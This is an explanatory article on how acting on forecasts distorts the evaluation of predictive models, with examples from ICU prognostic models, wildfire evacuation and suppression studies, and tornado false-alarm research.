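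*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reviews the same problem. In one hypothetical example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and a steroid, and the blood pressure holds. A standard evaluation counts the prediction as an overestimate of the risk. The models paired with the most successful treatments might therefore have the lowest accuracy after deployment, and clinicians might stop using them. The review recommends tracking how often staff follow a model's recommendations. When they nearly always do, a drop in accuracy could be a sign of success.

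A simulation gives some idea of the size of the effect on retraining. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), researchers used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate hospitals acting on a model's predictions. A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% if the hospital had already been using a kidney injury model, so developers can face this problem because of a model they had nothing to do with. Both ranges depend on how the researchers assumed staff would respond.

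The Scottish health service has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year and that family doctors can see. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes version 4, which developers trained on records from years when doctors could already act on version 3. If a condition produced a high score and doctors responded with closer follow-up, that condition might no longer look dangerous in the new data. The developers suggest showing doctors the higher of the version 3 and version 4 scores, which slightly worsens discrimination and calibration. In the invented county, this would mean continuing to warn the original 100 zones even after the new model rated them safe.

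### Harmful models that look accurate

A model can also do harm while its predictions remain accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer center that treats all its patients with end-stage disease with radiotherapy. The treatment has side effects, so the center decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, and the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center is now withholding it from the patients it would help most.

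Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumors and 40 with fast-growing tumors survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumors still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing tumors do. Under the new policy, 20 more people die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two groups is larger.

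The formal result covers a deliberately simple setting:

- The model uses one yes-or-no feature to predict a yes-or-no outcome.
- Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- After deployment, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and this includes one of the two groups but not the other.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

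Under these conditions only one group's treatment changes. The AUC rises if that group's outcomes move away from the other group's and falls if they move closer. A rise can mean harm or benefit, depending on what doctors did before. If they treated everyone and now withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook, a rise means harm. If they treated no one before, a rise means benefit when they now treat patients with a good outlook, and a fall means benefit when they now treat those at high risk. The last case matches the invented county, where the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.71 as the warnings spared 60 zones.

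In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUCs rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, even when the treatment had only a moderate effect. They recommend their rule for checking afterward whether a hospital that skipped a proper trial did any damage, not for approving new models. The AUC can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as when a model built in one hospital works poorly in another.

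Calibration is also an unreliable test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated on the old records and still calibrated after deployment, then for each group, either the treatment has not changed or it does not affect the outcome. In the county, a model that gave flagged zones an 80% risk would stay calibrated only if the warnings did not change that risk. The 40% forecast in the household example is consistent with this result because it was calibrated on the data it produced but not on records from when officials published a forecast of 0.

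Retraining can make a harmful model more confident. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They die without ECMO, and the retrained model lowers their predicted chance to zero. Fybish and Susnjak give a starker case, in which a high predicted risk of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

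The same thing could happen in an evacuation when help is scarce. Suppose a county has always sent buses to every neighborhood, and a new model predicts that people in a canyon with a single road are unlikely to get out in time. If officials send the canyon's buses elsewhere because they think the buses would do more good there, more people in the canyon will die, and the model's record will improve. That improvement would not be evidence that the officials made the right decision, although they may have.

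### Accuracy and preventable harm

Testing a model on records from before anyone acted on its alerts measures how well it finds people in danger, but not how well it finds people whom a warning would help. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, point out that the number of correct alerts is only an upper limit on the harm that the alerts could prevent. Comparing two models by this number is fair if the response to an alert reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. Otherwise, two models with the same accuracy can have very different benefits.

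Suppose that 200 zones are in danger. Half are in canyons where fire cuts the only road early, and half have several roads out. One model flags the 100 canyon zones and another flags the 100 with several roads, and each also flags 25 safe zones. On records from before deployment, both have a false alarm ratio of 20% and a sensitivity of 50%. If warnings prevent 10% of the harm in the canyons and 75% elsewhere, the canyon model's warnings spare 10 zones and the other model's spare 75. Because spared zones count as false alarms, the canyon model's false alarm ratio after deployment would be 28% and the other's would be 80%. An agency that compared them on the new records would choose the canyon model, even though its warnings prevent less harm.

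Timing can have the same effect. Schuler and colleagues simulated patients as points moving along a line, pushed to the right by a steady force and random gusts. A point that went too far counted as a bad outcome. The treatment was a single shove to the left, which could come too late if the point was already moving fast. On old data, a bad outcome followed 77% of alerts when the alarm went off at a predicted risk of 20%, and 80% of alerts when it went off at 40%. By this measure the later alarm was slightly better. In a simulated trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the earlier alarm prevented 606 bad outcomes with 907 alerts, and the later one prevented 74 with 495 alerts.

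The trial had some random error. With the alarm set at 80%, the model seemed to prevent 27 outcomes with 24 alerts, which is impossible because each alert can save at most one patient. But chance can't plausibly explain a difference as large as 606 to 74. Officials who wait for a more certain forecast before ordering an evacuation face the same problem, because the roads may be full by then.

A model can also score well by relying on signs of what professionals already know. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance,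 when they also excluded predictions made after doctors had ordered tests or treatments that suggested they suspected sepsis. Part of the fall may be because early predictions are based on less data. Still, an alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating has limited value. An evacuation model that used the number of fire engines at the scene as an input could have the same flaw.

Most comparisons of hospital early warning scores still use accuracy. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, ranked six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. A machine learning model came first with an AUC of 0.895, and the National Early Warning Score, which doesn't use AI, came second with 0.831. The ranking doesn't establish whether either score would prevent deaths, or which would prevent more. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive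 care units* notes that systematic reviews and randomized trials have found no clear clinical benefit from early warning scores, even though several studies confirm that the National Early Warning Score predicts deterioration.

Alerts can also change what staff do without helping patients. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomized trials of pop-up alerts for kidney injury, in which doctors changed their treatment but patients did no better overall. In the non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the control group. This result comes from only some of the hospitals in one trial, so it is weak evidence that the alerts were dangerous, but it is a good reason not to assume that falling accuracy means success just because staff are responding.

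### From patients to neighborhoods

The arithmetic for the 1,000 zones would be the same for 1,000 patients. It applies whenever people act on a forecast before the outcome occurs and the action works. The researchers who ran the critical care simulation also call their findings "equally applicable outside of health care settings" in *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan.

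Evacuations are easier to judge in one respect, because a fire that burns an evacuated neighborhood confirms the forecast, while a drop in blood pressure that fluids prevent is never observed. But the damage doesn't show how many people would have died without a warning, because some would have left without one, as many did in the Kincade Fire.

But evacuations are much rarer than medical emergencies. The Michigan hospital had 3,766 cases of sepsis in a little over two years, while a county might have one major fire in that time, or none, which is too few to compare a model's AUC before and after deployment. Rarity also makes the AUC misleading. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) argues this about hospital patients, who deteriorate at a rate of about 0.02 per patient-day. In the invented county, the model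 flags about 2.2% of the zones that are safe. If only one zone in 10,000 were in danger on a given day, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would still have an AUC of 0.89, but 99.6% of its alarms would be false. The ratio would be that high even if nobody responded to the warnings, so a high false alarm ratio isn't evidence that warnings work either.

Warning one neighborhood can also affect others, because they share roads. In medicine, one patient's treatment usually has little effect on other patients, although researchers have started to allow for such effects, as in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025). In an evacuation, these effects are hard to avoid. Suppose that traffic from the flagged zones traps people elsewhere, and casualties occur in 30 unflagged zones instead of 20. If warnings prevent 75% of the harm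 in flagged zones, the model's apparent sensitivity falls from 50% to 40%. If people in unflagged zones instead hear the warnings and leave too, and only 10 of those zones have casualties, it rises to 67%. The rule that van Amsterdam and colleagues derived no longer applies, because it requires one group's outcomes to stay the same. The share of harm that warnings prevent also depends on how many zones the county warns, since a model that flagged 500 zones would put far more cars on the same roads.

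Public alerts are also harder to study than hospital alerts. Hospital staff record when they order each test and treatment, which is how Kamran and colleagues could tell when doctors had begun to act, but nobody keeps a similar record of how a town's residents respond to a warning. Hospitals can also test an alert by switching it off for a randomly chosen group of patients and comparing the results, but a county can't do that with evacuation orders, so researchers have to estimate the effect of warnings in other ways. Apparent mistakes are also more visible to the public, because a family that spent the night in a shelter and came home to an undamaged house will remember the warning, while a patient whose blood pressure held may never know that there was an alert.

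## What do wildfire and evacuation models learn from past emergencies?

Counties don't record how each household responds to a warning, so researchers reconstruct evacuations by asking residents what they did or buying location data from their phones. Satellites and fire agencies provide better records of where fires burned. But both kinds of record reflect the response to the danger as well as the danger itself, and a model trained on them can confuse the two.

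### Surveys and phone locations

Kuligowski and colleagues analyzed their Kincade survey with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the answers into a probability of leaving. The model correctly predicted 77% of decisions in cross-validation, which tests a model on respondents left out of the fitting. Predicting "evacuate" for everyone would have scored 80%, the share of respondents who left. The team wanted to find which factors mattered rather than to beat that score, but the score is a useful baseline for models built to predict.

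A survey also can't show the effect of anything that doesn't vary among its respondents. None of the 270 said they had never evacuated from a wildfire before, so the team dropped past experience from its analysis. Its model can't predict how a town with no such experience would respond.

Phone data cover many more people but contain much less about each of them. According to *Saving lives in wildfire disasters with GPS data*, researchers studying the Kincade evacuation bought their data from Gravy Analytics, a location technology company. The data are anonymous, so Sun and colleagues could compare evacuation with social vulnerability only by combining the phone data for each census block group, a small census area. Phone locations show whether people lived in a zone under an evacuation order, but not whether they received the order or could see flames.

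Zhao and colleagues estimated from phone data that about 46% of people in the zones under a warning or an order left, compared with 80% in the survey. Some of the difference could come from errors in the phone data, since software has to infer where people live and which trips are evacuations. The survey was also open to anyone in Sonoma County, so it covered a different group of people. People who left may also have been more willing to answer a survey about evacuation. For that alone to explain the gap, they would have had to be almost five times as likely to respond as people who stayed.

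If people who left are more likely to answer a survey, whether or not they received an order, a logistic regression will overstate how many people leave, but it can still correctly estimate how much an order changes the odds of leaving. That estimate will be wrong if people who left because of an order are especially likely to respond. Memory could also bias the estimate, because the Kincade survey opened a year after the fire, and people who left may be more likely to remember an official telling them to.

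### Predicting who will leave

The language-model system in *From Perceptions to Decisions*, called FLARE, predicts who left by using answers to surveys taken after the Kincade Fire, the 2018 Carr Fire in California and the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado. It works in four steps:

1. A regression finds the questions that best predict how much danger people saw to themselves, their homes and their neighborhoods.
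2. A classifier chooses which of four sets of these questions is likely to give the best prediction for a particular person.
3. The language model reads that person's answers, summarizes how they perceived the danger and scores it from 1 to 5.
4. The language model predicts whether the person left. Its prompt includes similar cases that it previously got wrong, along with its own notes on why.

FLARE's developers compared it with logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), the language model GPT-4o on its own, and a hybrid choice model, which treats perceived risk as a hidden variable. The table gives FLARE's accuracy with Claude 3.5, the best of the three language models they tried. The last column is approximated from the share of respondents who left.

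| Trained on | Tested on | FLARE | Best of the four rivals | "Evacuate" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fires | All three fires | 89.5% | 73.8% | about 75% |
| Kincade | Kincade | 92.6% | 81.1% | about 80% |
| Marshall | Marshall | 91.0% | 76.0% | about 54% |
| Kincade | Marshall | 87.0% | 62.0% | about 54% |
| Marshall | Kincade | 76.5% | 80.0% | about 80% |

FLARE clearly beat its rivals in every test but the last, where the random forest scored 80% by predicting that everyone would evacuate. That prediction would be useless to an agency trying to find the people who will stay. FLARE was less accurate overall but identified 87% of those who stayed, although more than half of the people it predicted would stay had left. An agency deciding where to send deputies to knock on doors would probably still prefer FLARE. The system used Claude 3.5, which dates from 2024, and might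 well do better with a newer model.

FLARE's inputs include whether a person received an evacuation order and how they immediately reacted when an official first contacted them. Nobody can know that reaction before sending the order. FLARE's accuracy therefore measures how well it reconstructs past decisions, and an agency forecasting an evacuation would lack some of the inputs. To estimate what would have happened without an order, a user could change the order input from "yes" to "no", but would then have to delete the reaction or invent one. Even then, the prediction would describe how people without orders behaved, and those people may have differed in other ways, such as living farther from the fire.

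*Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (Polock, Dutta and Das, 2026) used a 2022 survey of people in wildfire-prone parts of California, Colorado and Oregon. Respondents were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers tend to be younger and better educated than the general population. After quality checks, 853 of 1,312 responses remained. The study first sorted households into six groups, such as well-prepared families with several cars and households with little access to a car. It then used household characteristics such as income, vehicles and pets to train models that predict how people travel and when they leave, with "early" defined as within about 5 to 20 minutes.

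The best model was right about timing 62% of the time and about transport 89% of the time. Transport, which Polock and colleagues describe as highly predictable, is easy to guess because most people travel by private car. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a model's agreement with the data exceeds chance (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.24 for timing and only 0.15 for transport. These figures imply that random guesses in the same proportions would have been right about 50% of the time for timing and 87% for transport, so the timing model beat chance by about 12 percentage points and the transport model by about two.

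These models don't take evacuation orders as an input, so they make the same prediction whether or not officials send one. Orders still affect the outcome, because the study counts people who wait for an official announcement as late leavers, and some of them would presumably leave early if the announcement came in the first five minutes. FLARE can represent an order, but an agency can't use either study to estimate how many more people would leave if it sent one.

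### How danger distorts the effect of an order

Officials usually order out the people in the most danger, and those people have other reasons to leave. Suppose 1,000 households are near a fire and 200 of them can see flames. An order raises every household's chance of leaving by 20 percentage points, from 70% to 90% for those that can see flames and from 20% to 40% for the rest. Officials order out most of the households that can see flames but only a fifth of the others.

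| | Households with an order | Of these, left | Households without an order | Of these, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flames visible | 160 | 144 (90%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| No flames visible | 160 | 64 (40%) | 640 | 128 (20%) |
| All | 320 | 208 (65%) | 680 | 156 (23%) |

A model that used only orders and departures would estimate the effect of an order at 42 points, more than twice the true figure. Half of the households with an order could see flames, compared with 6% of those without one, so the estimate includes departures that the flames caused. Comparing households in the same danger, as in the first two rows, gives the correct figure of 20 points. But this works only if the data include every sign of danger that influenced both the officials and the residents.

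In the Kincade survey, visible flames probably explain little of the link between orders and departures. The few respondents who saw flames before deciding mostly saw them on the day the fire started, while the largest orders went out three and four days later. Receiving an order was also almost unrelated to how much risk people said they had felt, with a correlation of 0.008. Other signs of danger are harder to rule out. For instance, officials used fire modeling to help choose the evacuation zones, and residents may have seen similar forecasts on the news.

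Kuligowski and colleagues included perceived risk in their regression, which accounts for some of this. In general, though, adjusting for perceived risk can hide part of an evacuation order's effect. If an order persuades people to leave by alarming them, comparing equally alarmed people leaves out that part of the effect.

Studies that use phone data can treat distance from the fire as a measure of danger. *Wildfire evacuation decision modeling using GPS data* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) found that distance was correlated with evacuation rates, and *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) compares distance with compliance in the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Officials tend to draw evacuation zones around the fire, so distance helps predict who receives an order as well as who leaves.

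*Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) used phone data to study the evacuation behavior of more than 800,000 people during Hurricane Irma in 2017. In regions that received orders between September 6 and 8, departures rose the day after the order. Orders on September 9 and 10 had no strong influence. The researchers concluded that officials should issue orders at least two days before landfall. That may be good advice, but the later orders would also have had little effect if most people willing to leave had already gone by September 9. The hurricane was also getting closer, so departures might have risen in the regions with earlier orders even without an order.

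### Fires that crews were fighting

Records of fire spread have a similar problem. A fire may have stopped at a ridge because there was little to burn there, or because a crew had cut a line along it. A model that has no data on crews learns how far fires spread when agencies fight them in the usual way. A family can use that to judge whether the fire will reach its house, but a commander deciding where to send crews needs to know what would happen with more or fewer of them.

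Adding the number of crews as an input can make a wildfire model more misleading, because agencies send more crews to fires they expect to grow. Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression*, found that a linear regression on US fire records associated more crews with faster growth. A more flexible machine learning model also predicted that extra crews would make a fire larger over part of the range of crew numbers. A dispatcher who relied on either model might keep crews away from the most dangerous fires.

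To address this, the team used *double machine learning*. One model predicts how much a fire will grow by the next day from its size, recent growth, weather, terrain and other recorded conditions, but not from the number of crews. Another uses the same conditions to predict how many crews the fire had. Each prediction comes from a model trained on other fires, so it can't rely on having memorized that fire. Subtracting the predictions from the actual figures leaves the parts of the growth and the crew count that the recorded conditions don't explain. A final model estimates how the unexplained part of the growth depends on the unexplained part of the crew count.

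Suppose that without crews, a fire would grow by 200 acres a day in calm weather and 1,000 in wind, and that each crew reduces that growth by 20 acres a day. The agency sends an average of 2 crews to fires in calm weather and 10 to fires in wind, with some variation.

| Fire | Crews | Growth (acres) | Crews compared with average for that weather | Growth compared with average for that weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
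| Calm | 1 | 180 | −1 | +20 |
| Calm | 3 | 140 | +1 | −20 |
| Windy | 9 | 820 | −1 | +20 |
| Windy | 11 | 780 | +1 | −20 |

A straight line fitted to the raw figures rises by about 74 acres per extra crew, but one fitted to the last two columns falls by 20 acres per crew, which is the true effect.

The fitted models can then predict growth for any number of crews x:

predicted growth = g(X) + f(x − m(X), X)

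Here X stands for the recorded conditions, g(X) is the growth expected under those conditions and m(X) is the number of crews that agencies would usually send. The function f gives the effect of sending more or fewer than usual. This prediction estimates the true effect of crews only under three conditions:

- *Consistency*: The growth on record must be what that number of crews would have produced. The team converted the total number of people on each fire into crews at a rate of 63 people per crew, so 63 people with bulldozers count the same as 63 with hand tools.
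- *No unrecorded confounding*: Nothing missing from the data may affect both crews and growth. If a commander sees the wind shift and calls for help, but the weather data miss the shift, crews will again seem to enlarge the fire.
- *Overlap*: Agencies must sometimes have sent each number of crews under similar conditions. If they always send crews to large fires near towns, the records can't show how such a fire would grow without any.

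Boussioux and colleagues note that these assumptions cannot be tested directly and that some bias may remain. The recorded conditions explained only about 30% of the variation in growth on the test data, compared with about 65% of the variation in crews.

With 8,336 daily observations of fires from 2015 to 2024, the method produced a smooth curve in which more crews meant less growth, with diminishing returns. The team reasonably required the final model never to predict more growth from more crews, so the direction of the curve isn't evidence that crews slow fires. The size of the effect also depends on how the team averaged four versions of the model. For each fire, they left out any version in which crews made almost no difference, which happened for 38% of fires in the version with the most inputs. Their reason was that a model with so many inputs may fail to use the crew numbers. But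 if crews really had little effect on some of those fires, leaving out these results exaggerates what crews can do.

The choice of data could have the opposite effect. Days with no recorded growth were ambiguous, so the team ended each fire's record before the first such day. Crews must have stopped the fire on some of those days, so the data omit some of their greatest successes. The team also removed days when a fire grew by more than about 4,000 acres, and it describes the result as a model of actively growing fires, not extreme ones.

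Boussioux and colleagues then used the model to plan where to send crews in the summers of 2023 and 2024. Compared with sending no crews, the best plans saved an estimated 332,000 acres, about twice as many as the best simple rule. That was only about 4% of the predicted burned area in 2023 and 2% in 2024. These figures are inflated because they come from the same model that chose the plans, and the search for the best plan favors those whose benefits the model overestimates. The software was also given the time and location of each fire's start in advance.

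If dispatchers adopted such plans, crew numbers would depend mostly on the recorded conditions. Later records would then be harder to learn from, because double machine learning relies on variation in crew numbers that those conditions don't explain.

### Simulated fires and edited landscapes

Simulations avoid this kind of confounding because researchers set the conditions. In *Interpretable Patch-Based Deep Learning for Wildfire Spread Prediction from Ensemble Simulations*, Lawenda, Krasicka and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10,584 simulated fires in Catalonia, Spain. The simulations covered every combination of 3 wind speeds, 8 wind directions and 441 ignition points, so wind was not correlated with where a fire started. The best models predicted the state of a simulated fire 30 minutes ahead with a correlation of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

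This score measures agreement with the simulator, and the study didn't test the models on real fires. Lawenda and colleagues also found that, of all the terrain and vegetation measures, the amount of fuel on the ground best predicted where fires burned. They point out that the fuel map came from the same classification the simulator uses to spread the fire, so part of this result may reflect how the simulator works. If the simulator is wrong about how quickly fire moves through brush, a model trained on it will repeat the mistake, even with more simulated fires to train on.

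These simulations varied only the wind and the ignition point, so they contain no information about crews. A modeler could add crews but would have to decide how effective they are. Boussioux and colleagues tested their planning software partly on a simple simulation in which each crew removes a fixed length of the fire's edge in each period. A model trained on such simulations would at best recover the number the modeler chose.

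Another approach is to train a model on real fires and then change its inputs. *FireGraphNet* (Paulvannan Kanmani, Esparza and Mostafavi, 2026) divided the landscape into hexagonal cells about a kilometer across and predicted which cells near a fire would burn in the next 12 hours. It used satellite records of 16 California fires and no data on crews. On five fires held back for testing, one version scored 0.071 in average precision, a measure of how well it ranked cells that burned above cells that didn't. Ranking cells by distance from the fire scored 0.037.

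They then edited up to 25 cells, as if someone had removed fuel or built a barrier, and ran the model again. On wind-driven fires, editing cells chosen with the model reduced the predicted spread 4 to 41 times as much as editing cells chosen at random. The paper calls these results "sensitivities of a learned model rather than estimates of suppression effect." On the 2020 CZU fire, random barriers increased the predicted spread, which makes little physical sense.

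Firefighting could also distort results like these. The barriers in the data include lakes, towns and farmland, and crews may fight a fire at the edge of a town. A model with no data on crews could attribute their effect to the barrier and overestimate the barrier's own effect. Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues recommend checking the predicted effects against independent simulations or documented results of real treatments.

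Evacuation simulations have no equivalent of fire physics for predicting how families decide to leave. Kuligowski and colleagues warn that current simulations lack a basis in behavioral theory and can grossly underestimate how long it takes to clear an area. To make them more realistic, modelers need to know how many households leave after an order and how quickly. The available figures come from the same surveys and phone records, which don't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the danger.

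## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

The number of households that leave after an order may also depend on how earlier orders turned out. After the Kincade Fire, almost everyone who had left had a home to return to. If residents concluded that leaving had been a waste of time, fewer of them would follow the next order, even if the Kincade order was the right decision.

The *cry-wolf effect* occurs when false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made it a research topic with his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he threatened people in a laboratory with painful shocks, then canceled the shocks, and found that each false alarm made the warnings less credible. The hypothesis is that people who stop believing a warning system become complacent and stop protecting themselves.

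Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, seems to fit this hypothesis. Nautilus reports that its dam-failure siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, in July 2020, a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed, and so many people fled that traffic stopped. The mayor says that when he drove to the evacuation site after alarms, nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the director of the senior center said the experience had left the center better prepared, and one town's experience can't show how people would have behaved with a reliable siren. A crew working on the siren system also triggered the first alarm by accident, whereas a false alarm in weather forecasting is often a reasonable prediction that didn't come true.

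### What researchers measure

Much of the field evidence comes from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Researchers have measured five different things:

- The *actual false alarm ratio* is the official figure for a county or region.
- The *perceived false alarm ratio* is how common residents think false alarms are.
- *Trust* is how far residents believe the agency or its warnings.
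- *Intended response* is what people say they would do in a future or imagined emergency.
- *Observed response* is what people did in a real one, although researchers usually have to take their word for it.

A county's actual false alarm ratio could rise without anyone noticing. People could also lose trust in warnings but still go to the basement, because it takes only a minute. Studies that measure different things can therefore have different results without contradicting each other.

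### Evidence from tornadoes

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the actual false alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado) was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The result was similar whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They estimated that a national fall in the ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. The study has no data on what people did when they heard the warnings.

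In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done during a recent tornado or tornado warning. They picked 17 such events between 2008 and 2010, phoned households in one affected county within about a month of each, and completed 804 interviews. The response rate was 11%, and the sample overrepresented women and people over 65.

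People in counties with a higher actual false alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. In the regression, each extra ten percentage points lowered the odds of acting by about 18%. If 80% of people would otherwise have acted, that would reduce the share to about 77%. The estimated drop in the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing was larger, at about 39%.

But people did not seem to know the ratio. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, even though the actual ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. In the regressions, the actual ratio didn't predict the perceived one, and the perceived one didn't predict whether people acted. This doesn't fit well with the cry-wolf hypothesis, in which false alarms matter because people notice them. Perhaps people learn from experience without being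 able to estimate the ratio. Or something else about these counties may have affected both the ratio and the response.

Differences between the storms could explain the result. The 17 events included violent tornadoes, two warnings with no tornado, and a tornado in the Bronx that came without a warning, but the regression did not include a measure of storm strength. Trainor and colleagues also averaged each county's ratio over three years, including the year of the event. A warning with no tornado would therefore raise the county's ratio and also give people less reason to act. The ratio could take at most 17 values, one for each event, so an analysis that treats the 804 interviews as independent will make the result look more precise than it is. The researchers urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

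*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's false alarm ratio, the share of its tornado warnings that were false alarms, did not predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado alert. The researchers surveyed 4,162 adults online in 12 southeastern states and used zip codes to match each person to their county's actual ratio over the previous five years. Respondents put the ratio at 39% on average, when it was really about 87%. The correlation between their estimates and the actual ratios was about 0.01.

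This contradicts the earlier study, because both compared actual false-alarm ratios with what people said they had done. Chance in the second study is unlikely to explain the difference. Given its margins of error, the odds of acting could fall by at most about 6% for each extra ten points on the ratio, compared with the 18% that Trainor and colleagues estimated. However, Lim and colleagues asked about past tornadoes instead of calling people soon after one, so their respondents had more time to forget. A county's ratio is also a rough guide to one person's experience, since a warning may cover only part of the county.

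People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they had acted, with odds about 8% higher for each extra ten points in the perceived false alarm ratio. So were people who thought alerts were more accurate. Both could be true if people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. In that case, the survey wouldn't show that false alarms make anyone more careful.

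Lim and colleagues also asked people who hadn't acted why not. Respondents could choose several reasons. Of these people, 1,341 said they hadn't believed the storm was a threat, 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate, and 868 said they thought, from previous experience, that they weren't in danger. That experience could have been a false alarm or a storm that passed safely.

According to Lim and colleagues, Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and weakened their intentions to respond. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that undergraduates in Nebraska who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

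| Study | False alarms | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual ratio | Reported action | Less action where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action | No clear link |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual ratio | Reported action | No clear link |
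| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Reported action | More action where people perceived more false alarms |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived false alarms and misses | Trust and intentions | Lower trust and weaker intentions |

Hurricane research gives less support to the hypothesis. Trainor and colleagues cite several studies, including Dow and Cutter's 1998 study of repeated hurricane evacuations, in which earlier false alarms had no significant effect on whether people took protective action. Forecasters track a hurricane for days, so residents can often see why officials were worried even if the storm turns away. A tornado warning may give residents only minutes, and if no tornado appears, they may never learn what prompted it.

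### Regional differences

Places where false alarms are more common also differ in other ways. The Southeast has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which raise concern about false alarms there. It also has most US tornado deaths and many mobile homes, which offer little protection. A comparison between regions could therefore find more deaths where false alarms are common even if nobody ignored a warning.

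Simmons and Sutter adjusted for tornado frequency, tornado intensity and the length of advance warning, among other things. But the false-alarm ratio may depend on where people live. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if it can't confirm that a tornado occurred, and in a thinly populated area there may be nobody to see one. People there may also live farther from a hospital. If the regression did not fully account for these differences, its estimate of the deaths caused by false alarms would include some that had other causes.

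The survey by Lim and colleagues is a rough test of this explanation, because they studied a single region and adjusted for the state where each person lived. If regional differences were behind the earlier results, the link between the actual ratio and behavior should shrink or disappear, and it did. But most of the counties had very high ratios, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been a false alarm. The test therefore isn't decisive, since people may react to a rise from 40% to 60% but not to one from 80% to 100%.

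### Experiments

Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who gets the false alarms. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), 2,000 UK residents played a ten-season online game. They started each season with 500 points and saw the forecast probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or higher. They then stated the most they would pay for protection. Extreme weather would wipe out all the points of anyone without protection. At the end, participants received up to £5 based on how they had done in one season picked by the computer.

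The researchers assigned participants in rotation to three forecast systems. One was accurate, and about 25% of its warnings were false alarms. Another exaggerated many low risks, and about 58% of its warnings were false alarms. The third understated many high risks, so extreme weather often came without a warning. In the tenth season all three systems gave accurate forecasts, and the researchers compared how much participants offered.

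| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many missed events | 349 points | 202 points |

People who had seen many false alarms offered about 8% less after a warning, a small cry-wolf effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The effect persisted, as false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the three seasons just before it.

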